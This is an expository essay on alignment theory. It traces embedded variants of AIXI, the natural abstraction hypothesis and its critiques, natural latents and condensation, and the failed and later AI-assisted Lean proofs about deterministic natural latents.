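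Self-AIXI, introduced in 2023, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and plans only one step ahead. It assumes that its policy and environment are independent, which makes it less general than joint AIXI.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), which predates the forum dispute, made the most radical proposal. It proposed measuring the intelligence of agents that their environment computes and can modify. In the extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape. This removes the boundary between agent and environment behind the anvil problem, but the resulting theory assumes very little. Wyeth and Hutter weren't convinced that such a theory is useful, and Soares had complained that it requires someone to supply the agent's beliefs about the world in advance.

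*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) discusses joint AIXI directly, but focuses more on other agents than on the anvil problem. An agent that treats its policy and its environment as separate can't represent a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that reasons as it does, so the paper recommends hypotheses that describe agent and environment together. Joint AIXI has such hypotheses, but the paper agrees that Wyeth and Hutter meant it to illustrate what goes wrong, not to offer a solution. It adds that joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute to be covered by joint AIXI's own hypotheses. Giving the agent a joint distribution is therefore not enough, because the distribution must also be able to describe that agent. The reflective oracle was meant to make this possible.

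A month later, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) started from the environment instead, treating it as a universal computer that simulates the agent along with everything else. Its framework, which isn't a version of AIXI, measures what the agent can do by the complexity of the agent's behaviour relative to that environment.

*From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI as the upper bound on a standard measure of machine intelligence. This is consistent with Wyeth and Hutter's proofs, because the measure scores agents only in worlds that can't change the agent.

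## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says

People care about things like trees, families and music, not about the positions of atoms. If an AI divides the world into completely different concepts, it is hard even to specify what people want from it. John Wentworth, co-author of the toy theorem about final states, proposed that this problem may be smaller than it looks, because the structure of the world makes certain concepts natural and many kinds of mind will end up using them. He called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Unlike AIXI, it has never had an exact definition, and outsiders wrote its most careful statement.

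### Three claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

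A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, one only needs to know the angle the gear has turned through. People also think about the angle, and if the convergence claim is true, so will most AI systems that have to run a gearbox.

Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He saw convergence as more mathematical and hoped to prove theorems about it, but thought researchers would need experiments to find out which theorems to aim for. He planned to simulate realistic systems, compute what information survives at a distance, and check whether trained models had learned it. Ideally, this would produce a "thermometer for abstractions" that researchers could use on any environment.

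A commenter asked whether one could test convergence by seeing if different systems make the same predictions. Wentworth said no, because the claim is about the structures systems use internally, which can differ even when the predictions match. He also wasn't sure which intelligent systems the claim covered. He thought the answer had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include training neural networks.

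Readers sometimes took him to be claiming more. According to one summary, he was about 70% confident that systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values. He replied that 70% was his confidence that the hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%, but he was less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions.

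### Nine claims

By 2023 Wentworth had spread the theory over so many posts that newcomers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long distillation that March, after checking their understanding with him in person and showing him a draft. They thought people had been conflating the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn roughly the same abstractions, with the redundant information hypothesis, which is a mathematical account of what those abstractions are.

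They divided universality into four claims:

- Most cognitive systems learn some subset of the same abstractions.
- These abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A gear's speed and its temperature belong to it, but the endless ways of combining the two into one number do not.
- Any sufficiently general system can learn any of them. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples.
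- Humans and machine learning models both use them.

Information is redundant if one can recover it from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but one can't work out the velocity of a particular atom from a distant patch. The distillation again lists four claims: that natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, that one can define redundancy exactly, that most information isn't redundant, and that this is because noise and chaos wipe it out over distance. Counting abstractability, there are nine claims in total.

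One candidate definition of redundancy uses a resampling procedure that repeatedly picks a variable and replaces its value with a new one drawn at random given the values of all the others. Information about the original values is redundant if it remains after many repetitions.

### Two theorems

Chan, Lang and Jenner also turned two of Wentworth's proof sketches into formal proofs, though some technical conditions on the second still needed work.

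The Telephone theorem is named after the children's game. Suppose players pass a message of two yes-or-no answers down a line. Each player repeats the first answer perfectly but reverses the second 10% of the time. The second answer is correct with 90% probability after one step, 82% after two and 50.6% after twenty. By then it is barely better than a coin toss, so players far down the line can rely only on the first answer.

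Let X₀ be the original message and Xₜ be what player *t* says, where each player hears only the previous player. The information Xₜ gives about X₀ is P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probability of each possible original message given what player *t* says.

1. The information that Xₜ carries about X₀ can only fall from one player to the next, and it can't fall below zero. So it levels off.
2. Once it has almost levelled off, someone who has heard a much later player would learn almost nothing more about the original by also hearing player *t*.
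3. So P(X₀ | Xₜ) is almost the same for both players, and in the limit it stops changing.

The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is about summaries of data. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with an unknown average and spread. However many people one measures, the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares, along with the number of people, contain everything the data reveal about the curve. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The classic theorem applies to independent measurements. If a summary of fixed size is always sufficient, then, under some technical conditions, the probability of each measurement *x* has the form

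P(x | Θ) = h(x) × exp(U(Θ) · g(x)) / Z(Θ)

Here Θ stands for the unknown quantities, and g(x) is what *x* adds to the summary. For heights, g(x) consists of *x* and *x*². U(Θ) gives the weight of each part of g(x), h(x) doesn't depend on Θ, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form are called exponential families, and they are relatively easy to work with.

Wentworth's generalization lets each variable interact directly with a few others. If a small summary is still sufficient for a large system, the distribution has the same simple form, with a limited number of exceptions. He had hoped to use this to show that natural abstractions result in simple distributions. But he told the three that his proof of the link with redundant information had failed, and that he now thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

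### What the theorems leave unsupported

Wentworth wrote that, by the Telephone theorem, distant parts of a system interact only through "some relatively low-dimensional summary", and he called this claim "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that it doesn't follow. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every player in a game of telephone repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is the entire message.

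They noticed a smaller problem with Wentworth's statement that information lasts only in quantities that are exactly equal between two parts of a system. In the game above, the evidence about the second answer gets weaker at every step, so the evidence from two neighbours is equal only in the limit. Wentworth's original post explained this, but a later summary of his left it out.

They also described several larger gaps:

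- The theorems concern how much information something contains, not how hard it is to extract. A well-encrypted message may contain all the information in the original and still be useless to someone without the key. Two minds could therefore have "the same" abstraction in this sense without being able to translate it.
- The definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so that the position of one reveals something about the other. A physicist could instead record their centre of mass and the distance between them, and neither of these need reveal anything about the other. The redundancy has gone, though the system is the same.
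- The theorems describe infinite distances, while people use abstractions at ordinary ones. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not in another galaxy.
- Nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, he had published no major experiments. Other people's evidence was mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found that networks trained on a task from group theory learned different representations, even with the same architecture and order of data.

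### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth accepted most of this in the comments. He fully agreed about encodings and infinite limits, and had been working on both. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim" about the size of summaries. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat a deterministic constraint as roughly equivalent to a small summary, which he said was "arguably not true in general at all".

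He defended his choice of variables on the grounds that physical influence is local, which he thought gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, into patches of space and time. One of the three wasn't convinced, because a centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a physicist to use, and added that many small local changes of description can combine into a large one.

Wentworth also defended his informality. He argued that researchers should add formality only once they know it is the right formality, and that academic incentives push people to make work defensible at the expense of finding the truth. He hadn't known the best way to handle finite systems, so he had written sketches at a level of precision that he expected to survive. The co-author was sympathetic, but had not realized from the posts that Wentworth saw the results this way, because most of his writing had suggested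 that a large part of the theory was finished. Wentworth then admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

The distillation made clear what the claims were and which of them had proofs, but it didn't convey as well how far apart the two sides were. One of its authors later wrote that Wentworth had seemed mostly to agree with the list of claims, and that they hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, yet his writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the author's own view. The author regretted not making this difference clearer.

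### Soares's complaint

Soares published a separate review soon afterwards and said that the distillation was better overall. He had pursued the same idea at MIRI. In his version, someone predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time can do no better than use the energy of the gas, short of simulating every collision. Even a superintelligence would have to use energy, or something equivalent. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this respect.

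He questioned Wentworth at length and tried to follow the resampling theorem by building small examples. The examples kept failing because the theorem requires infinitely many variables, and he objected that there are only finitely many windows. He also found an infinite case in which the answer wasn't the limit of the answers for larger and larger finite cases.

Soares objected that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result assumes a small sufficient summary exists, when the question is why the world contains so many of them. Wentworth had been confusing the size of this summary with the size of the unknown quantities it is about. He agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked Soares for finding it.

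Soares had more success with a claim about markets. Wentworth had argued that markets, unlike single agents, pass up certain gains. Soares illustrated this with two people and two offers. The first offer would cost Alice $1 and give Bob $3, so Alice refuses it. The second reverses their roles, so Bob refuses it, and each misses a net gain of $2. But if Alice and Bob are capable reasoners, they will accept both offers, or accept one and share the proceeds. The abstract version of this objection had failed to get through several times, but Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

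Soares's main complaint was that Wentworth made impressive claims in English and said he had mathematics to support them, but the mathematics turned out to be only suggestive. Soares thought this damaged a kind of trust that theorists depend on. He had wondered whether Wentworth only meant that his beliefs and theorems felt related, but Wentworth denied this after reading the draft.

### Minds that don't share abstractions

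By the end of 2024 people were arguing again about what the hypothesis meant. *Abstractions are not Natural* claimed that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike. In its main example, two players each control a cursor on a 6-by-6 grid and can turn pixels black or white. Player A gets points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B gets points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle". The players have the same world, senses and memory, and differ only in what they want.

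The author also argued that a system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue", and that a tarantula won't learn "Bulgaria" even if it is exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history. If defenders make exceptions for all such cases, they are left claiming only that similar minds with similar senses, surroundings and goals form similar concepts, which is nearly trivial.

Wentworth replied that the environments do have to be similar, but the goals and selection pressures don't. He called a failure to converge across different goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But the systems must have fairly general capabilities, which the pixel players lack. A narrow agent will typically use only some of the natural abstractions in its environment. The systems' senses can also differ, though systems with very different senses need to be more capable before they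 converge. Humans, for example, can't see infrared but came to find the concept useful.

The author asked whether the universe forces capable agents to use natural abstractions. Wentworth said it was more that the alternatives take far too much computation. An agent could simulate every particle, but that might take exponentially more computing power.

This answer makes the hypothesis testable only if people can measure a mind's general capability independently of which abstractions it can use. Wentworth wrote that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that is part of what "general" means, fully general minds can use the same abstractions by definition, and no experiment could find a counterexample.

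Another commenter thought that the important part of the theory concerned environments, not minds. By then the author had noticed that people kept agreeing that many systems don't share abstractions, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis without counting this against it. So the author asked this commenter what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The commenter answered that it would be evidence against it if different AI systems didn't converge in how they represent reality. They added that the hypothesis is true under a restricted set of assumptions, rather than simply true or false, and that the question is how restricted the set is. A reader of the 2023 distillation had raised a similar worry, that the word "most" lets a defender dismiss any two systems that differ.

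A third reader called it "deeply silly" to deny that natural abstractions exist, and offered the counting numbers as proof. This treats the hypothesis as a claim that at least one exists. Here are the main readings and what each predicts:

| Reading | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some natural abstractions exist | Many different minds share at least one concept, such as number | Almost nothing |
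| Similar minds converge | Systems with the same senses, limits, surroundings and goals form the same concepts | Near-identical systems with different concepts |
| General minds converge (Wentworth) | Capable systems with different goals use the same discrete set, and narrow ones use parts of it | Capable systems with unrelated concepts, or concepts that shade into one another |
| The world has good summaries | Little information survives at a distance in realistic simulations | Systems whose fine details keep mattering far away |
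| Convergence holds under certain assumptions | Systems that satisfy the assumptions have matching concepts | A mistake in the proof, or a lack of real systems that satisfy the assumptions |

The pixel-player example doesn't refute any of these. It does show that a shared world isn't enough to produce shared concepts, though some of the shorter statements of the hypothesis seem to imply that it is. One commenter suggested putting both players on the same board, where A would need the concept of a rim to predict what B will do. That fits Wentworth's reading well, but it also changes the environment.

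Soares had predicted instead that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its design, training and goals. Minds could then draw on the same stock of concepts and still have trouble understanding each other.

### From shared concepts to translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered a narrower question about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent, meaning that either part on its own is also enough to work it out. The temperature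 of a gas comes close to being a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

This largely answers Soares's complaint about windows, because the theorem works for two variables and tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who saw only the second batch could nearly always tell which side it was, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

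Other objections from 2023 remain. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, so the choice of variables is now an explicit assumption. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the calculation could still be too hard. Many systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say they didn't focus mainly on why different minds would converge. They offer only an intuition that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that suffice.

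### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat published a related theory in 2025. Demski's *Condensation* explains it using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

Suppose that an answer about fluid mechanics takes 40 pages and one about population dynamics takes 30, and that both also need the same 20 pages on differential equations. The clerk then fetches:

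| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Three notebooks, with the equations separate | 60 | 50 | 90 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor, and it identifies differential equations as a separate concept. In the formal theory, latents replace notebooks and entropy (average information) replaces pages. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the latents fetched contain no more information than the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond.

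In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Gillen and Chiang worked out how the two theories are related. Anyone with a natural latent can turn it into a condensation, though this doubles the error. In the other direction, a good condensation yields many natural latents of a weaker kind, which can be recovered from all but one of the observations. It yields the ordinary kind for any group of observations that has no further structure inside it. The agreement theorem for natural latents then becomes a special case of Eisenstat's. His version also covers hierarchies, such as points that form clusters within larger groups, but it guarantees less about each piece, because Alice's latent for a cluster may depend on Bob's latent for the larger group as well as on his latent for the cluster.

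Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, that perfect condensation is often impossible, and that the results depend on the assumption that visitors ask several questions at once, which is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible.

People also describe what condensation shows in different ways. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming that. Demski thinks the mathematics of condensation, as it stands, doesn't reflect these reservations, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct. Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) sums up the paper's claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and *Research directions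 in condensation* (2026) calls the main result the objectivity theorem.

Condensation could therefore replace natural latents as the general mathematical theory, but it doesn't replace the 2021 hypothesis, which was a claim about real minds in the real world. Both newer theories narrow the convergence claim by making it conditional. If minds organize the same information well enough, their concepts can be translated into one another. Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that real minds do converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks. This is evidence of general agreement, but it doesn't show that the shared concepts are natural latents or that they come from a good condensation.

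## The natural latents theorem: a failed proof and its replacement in Lean

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob required that either part of the world alone be enough to work out Alice's latent. Their earlier results had used a looser kind of natural latent. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that the looser kind has no real advantage. They then announced their own proof, but two readers found a mistake in it. In August 2026 Lorell used AI models to produce a different proof in Lean.

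### Two kinds of natural latent

Let X and Y be the observed variables, and let L be a latent, which can depend on both of them and on chance. The definitions use two quantities, measured here in bits. The entropy H(L|X) is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(X;Y|L) is the average amount that someone who knows L learns about either X or Y from seeing the other.

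A stochastic natural latent keeps three errors small:

- I(L;Y|X) is what Y adds about L for someone who knows X.
- I(L;X|Y) is what X adds about L for someone who knows Y.
- I(X;Y|L) is the mediation error, the part of the connection between X and Y that L fails to explain.

A deterministic natural latent also needs a small mediation error, but H(L|X) and H(L|Y) replace the first two errors. Someone who knows only X must now be able to work out L, which is a stronger requirement than Y adding nothing about L.

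Suppose two newspapers report the same football match, and their reports have only the winner in common. The winner is then a natural latent of both kinds, with no error. Let L be the winner and the result of a private coin toss. Neither newspaper mentions the coin, so reading the second one still adds nothing about L, and the stochastic errors stay at zero. But someone who has read one newspaper doesn't know how the coin landed, so H(L|X) is 1 bit. A stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of noise like this.

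When the errors are exactly zero, one can always remove the noise. The values of X and Y then fall into blocks, such as "home win" and "away win". Each value belongs to only one block, and X and Y are independent within a block, so the block's name is a deterministic natural latent.

Small errors make this harder. Let X and Y each be 500 rolls of the same loaded die. The die's bias is roughly a stochastic natural latent, but nobody could work out its later decimal places from the rolls. A reader of the bounty announcement, using coins instead of dice, suggested keeping only the first binary digit of the bias. This makes the latent easy to recover, but the two batches of tosses are no longer close to independent given that digit alone. Dropping each digit lowers one kind of error and raises the other, and a proof would have to show that some number of digits always keeps both small.

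### Two noisy bits

The smallest interesting case has only two bits. X is a fair coin toss, and Y equals X with probability 0.9. Someone who knows X has 0.469 bits of uncertainty left about Y, so X and Y share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. These are the deterministic errors for some simple choices of L, rounded to three places:

| Latent | Uncertainty given X | Uncertainty given Y | Mediation error | Total |
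|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always the same value) | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.007 | 0.476 |
| Both bits | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.938 |

The constant explains nothing, so the whole 0.531 bits is mediation error. The copy explains everything but is hard to guess from Y.

No other function of X and Y has a lower total than the copy. The four combinations of X and Y can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours have the same X or the same Y: 00, 01, 11, 10. If L takes different values for two neighbours, the bit they share doesn't determine L, and this uncertainty adds half of 0.469 bits to the total on average. Unless L is constant, its value must change at least twice around the ring, so its total is at least 0.469 bits even before the mediation error is added.

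A latent L that involves chance can have a lower total error. When X and Y agree, L takes their shared value 95.5% of the time and the other value 4.5% of the time. When they differ, L is a coin toss. The three stochastic errors are then 0.100, 0.100 and 0.069, which add up to 0.269. The best deterministic total is about 1.75 times as high.

### What Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this ratio can never get very large. In the form that Lorell eventually proved, there is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values,

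best deterministic total ≤ C × best stochastic total

The bounty was for a proof about the largest of the three errors instead of their total. The proof had to show that if a stochastic latent has all three errors below some ε, then a deterministic latent exists with all three errors below roughly ε, give or take a factor of 2 or 3. Judged by its largest error, the third latent in the table is better than the copy, since none of its errors is above 0.234. The bound had to hold for errors of every size and shrink to zero along with ε. Without the second requirement the problem is trivial, because the constant latent always qualifies if ε is large enough. Wentworth and Lorell said they might also pay part of the $500 for a good counterexample.

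They wanted the result because deterministic natural latents are essentially unique, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains. In the exact case, suppose that X and Y each reveal L, and let M be any variable that makes X and Y independent. Given M, what X reveals gives no information about what Y reveals. Since both reveal L, M must determine L. If L also makes X and Y independent, the same argument shows that L determines anything else that X and Y each reveal. Two deterministic natural latents therefore determine each other, or approximately do when the errors are small.

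Stochastic natural latents have no such guarantee, since two of them can contain different noise. Wentworth and Lorell had used them in an earlier paper for the ILIAD conference because they cover more cases, but this put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything. If the conjecture was true, they could use the cleaner definition without losing generality. It would also help with data, because stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to find in a dataset by looking for three variables each of which explains the connection between the other two.

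### A factor of 9

On 22 August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They closed the bounty and said they expected the result to be the foundation for basically all their later work on natural latents.

The proof first replaces any stochastic natural latent L with a new latent L′, whose value is drawn from the probability distribution of L given X. Since L′ is drawn using X alone, Y gives no further information about L′ once X is known, and the first error falls to zero. The other two errors may rise. For the coin-tossing latent above, the three errors go from 0.100, 0.100 and 0.069 to 0, 0.225 and 0.194.

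The next part starts from L′ and looks for a latent that is at least as good on all three errors and can't be improved on one without getting worse on another. Wentworth and Lorell derived that any two values of such a latent that can occur with the same observation give the same predictions, so they can be merged without making any error worse. Once all such values are merged, each observation fixes the latent's value, which makes the latent deterministic. This had been a "big and very welcome surprise" to them.

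A commenter tried the idea on a bathroom in which the temperature determines both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Nobody can read the exact temperature off a mirror, but one could merge all the temperatures that fog it into one value and the rest into a second. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror fogs up at roughly the temperatures that give people goose pimples. The proof shows only that a suitable latent exists and doesn't provide a procedure for merging.

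The proof depended on a bound on the error that resampling adds. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a separate post by Wentworth and Lorell, claimed that resampling never raises the second error above nine times the larger of the first two.

Each error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average cost of making predictions from a distribution Q when the true distribution is P. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. KL divergences are awkward to combine because they don't behave like distances. Going from P to Q and then from Q to R can cost much less than going straight from P to R. The proof got around this in three steps:

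1. Replace L with a blank most of the time. A blank carries no information, so all the errors shrink by the same factor. If the claim failed for some latent, it would therefore also fail for one with errors as small as you like, so it is enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
2. When the errors are tiny, the KL divergence is almost exactly twice the squared Hellinger distance. This is an ordinary straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.
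3. Straight-line distances add up in the usual way. The resampled distribution is at most three steps from where it should be, and each step is at most √ε long, up to a constant that cancels. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched by computer for the worst case. The highest ratio they found, counting the first two errors together, was around 4. This suggested that the true factor was about 8, perhaps lower.

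### Where the proof broke

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to attempt the bounty as a project with the research group Dovetail. When Wentworth and Lorell announced their proof first, Harwood and Gillen decided to study it and try to improve the factor. In October 2025, after about 20 hours, they found that step 2 was wrong.

The approximation in step 2 requires P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome. Replacing L with a blank shrinks P and Q by the same factor, which makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio unchanged.

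For example, L might have two values, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 under P, and 0.0001 and 0.9999 under Q. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.596 and the approximation gives 0.193, about a third of the correct figure. Replacing L with a blank 999 times out of 1,000 reduces the KL divergence to 0.000596 and the approximation to 0.000193, which is still about a third. If Q gives the first value an even smaller probability, the KL divergence keeps growing while the Hellinger distance hardly changes, so a limit on the distance doesn't limit the error.

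One reader had been suspicious of step 1 because it felt "like magic", and was happy with the rest. Step 1 is correct on its own, but it was a mistake to think that it justified step 2.

The theorem was false as well as unproved. Harwood and Gillen had a counterexample in which resampling increased the error more than tenfold, and they had found it before they found the mistake in the proof. Gillen was sure at first that it was a rounding error and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples during their own search and had dismissed them for the same reason. This was understandable, since the examples put nearly all the probability on one outcome. In one version, others have probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle reliably alongside ordinary numbers. Harwood and Gillen switched to sympy, a program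 that can calculate to any precision, and the counterexample survived. (They also found a bug in sympy, and later switched again.)

Wentworth and Lorell replied the same day and posted updates as they checked. In the first, they noted that the leftover term in the approximation is multiplied by a probability that also goes to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. By the next update they agreed that the step failed. They then showed that increasing one number in Harwood and Gillen's example could make the ratio as large as they liked, so the theorem would fail even with a looser factor, such as 50 or 1,000. They put the chance that this was a fatal flaw "for a pretty big chunk of our theory" at over 80%.

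They did rescue a related result within the thread, with some help from a language model. Let Q be the distribution in which L depends only on X, let S be the one in which it depends only on Y, and let R be what results from imposing the first condition and then the second. Then

KL(P‖R) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + KL(P‖S)

Every divergence in the replacement theorem averages over the original distribution P. The failed theorem needed one that averages over the resampled distribution. This was the difficult part, because an outcome can be so rare under P that it hardly counts towards the original errors, yet become common after resampling.

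The paper on natural latents had already been published by then. Wentworth and Lorell had written in the accompanying post that they could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", and they added an update saying that the proof of the conjecture had a fatal flaw. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't use the conjecture, so it was unaffected, but they could no longer be sure that it also covered every case in which only a stochastic natural latent was known to exist.

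### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that resampling is safe if errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q is the mean of their KL divergences from their average. The average is always at least half of P, so P divided by the average is never more than 2. An outcome with almost no probability under Q can therefore no longer make the error arbitrarily large.

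The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so the three-step argument works without any approximation. Write ε₁ for the error that resampling removes and ε₂ for the other one of the same kind. After resampling, ε₂ becomes at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

If the two errors were initially equal, this limit is nine times either of them, the same factor as in the failed theorem. A similar limit holds for the mediation error, and neither error can exceed five times the sum of the original three errors.

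This proof is correct, but it proves a related claim rather than the original one, and it wasn't clear how much the change mattered. Lorell thought the new measure looked "somewhat ad-hoc" and wanted a better reason for choosing it. A commenter argued that KL divergence should not be symmetric, since it measures the inefficiency of using a false model when another is true. If minds settle on natural abstractions because other ways of modelling the world are less efficient, that inefficiency seems to be the right thing to measure. The proof also covered only resampling, and the merging part of the original argument used the old measure.

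### Looking for the true ratio

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the conjecture. Resampling had failed as a way to turn stochastic latents into deterministic ones, but good deterministic latents might still exist.

In November 2025, Harwood used two simple latents in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* to bound the total error of the best deterministic latent. For any X and Y, a constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y). A copy of X has an error of H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and a copy of Y has an error of H(Y|X). The best deterministic total is therefore at most the smallest of these three values, which is 0.469 in the two-bit example. A proof that no stochastic latent has a total error below, say, a third of that minimum would establish the conjecture with C = 3.

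This can't work in general, as a commenter later pointed out. Let X and Y each be a string of 20 random bits, where the first 10 are the same in both strings and the rest are unrelated. The shared 10 bits are a natural latent with zero error of either kind. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all 10 bits, so the argument would require an error of at least 10/3 bits. A proof along these lines would need better candidates than constants and copies.

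By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had made several failed attempts at a proof, which they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In one, they treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic latents, hoping to use the errors of the deterministic latents to bound its error from below. But the standard inequality for mixtures bounds a mixture's error from above, by the average error of its parts. Other inequalities do give lower bounds, but the ones they tried introduced a factor that grew without limit.

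Their computer searches were more encouraging. For two fair bits that agree some fixed share of the time, they identified the form of the best stochastic latents, which include the coin-tossing latent above. The ratio of the best deterministic total to the best stochastic total peaks at about 1.82, when the bits agree about 89% of the time. The constant and the copy are equally good at that point. They nearly had a proof for this family. They had shown that small changes to their latent make it worse, but had not ruled out that larger changes could improve it. Searches over other pairs of bits found no higher ratio, and for variables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

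They considered this moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true, but it was weaker evidence about the size of C. With more values per variable, their program increasingly got stuck on latents that were only locally optimal, so they couldn't say much about larger cases. The computer search in the resampling post had also pointed to a modest worst case when there was none. Harwood and Gillen thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

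### From 1,771 to 96

The replacement took seven months. On 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell posted a proof that the models had written in Lean. It shows that for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic function of X and Y has a total error no more than 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Readers checked separately that the Lean statement expresses the intended conjecture.

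Someone else had already spent about two weeks trying to get Anthropic's Claude Fable to do the same thing. The model produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. They didn't trust the proof, so they asked the model to formalize it. They gave up after a week in which the formalization always seemed a couple of sessions from finished. The model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and they couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid. Lorell's proof compiled in Lean, so nobody had to judge for themselves whether its steps were valid.

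The factor of 1,771 is much worse than the previous year's 9, and it is too large to be useful in small cases. For the two noisy bits, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 476 bits, but a constant latent already has a total error of only 0.531 bits. For two fair bits, the best deterministic total is never above half a bit, so the theorem adds something only when the stochastic total is below about 0.0003 bits. But the conjecture was mainly about what happens as the errors shrink to zero, and any fixed C is enough for that.

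Other people soon began to lower the bound, mostly by giving the problem to AI models. Claude Fable brought it down to 698, and a later version reached 96. The contributor who posted that version was optimistic that the bound would soon reach single digits. Lorell expected the true value to be around 2 to 5. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a version in Lean for any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

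The lower bound on C has also changed. Lorell repeatedly got about 1.838 in tests and took this to be roughly the true value of C, which agreed with Harwood and Gillen's findings. A commenter doubted this and soon raised the lower bound to 1.948. The numerical searches had correctly indicated that C is finite but underestimated its value, which lies between 1.948 and 96.

### A stronger version that is false

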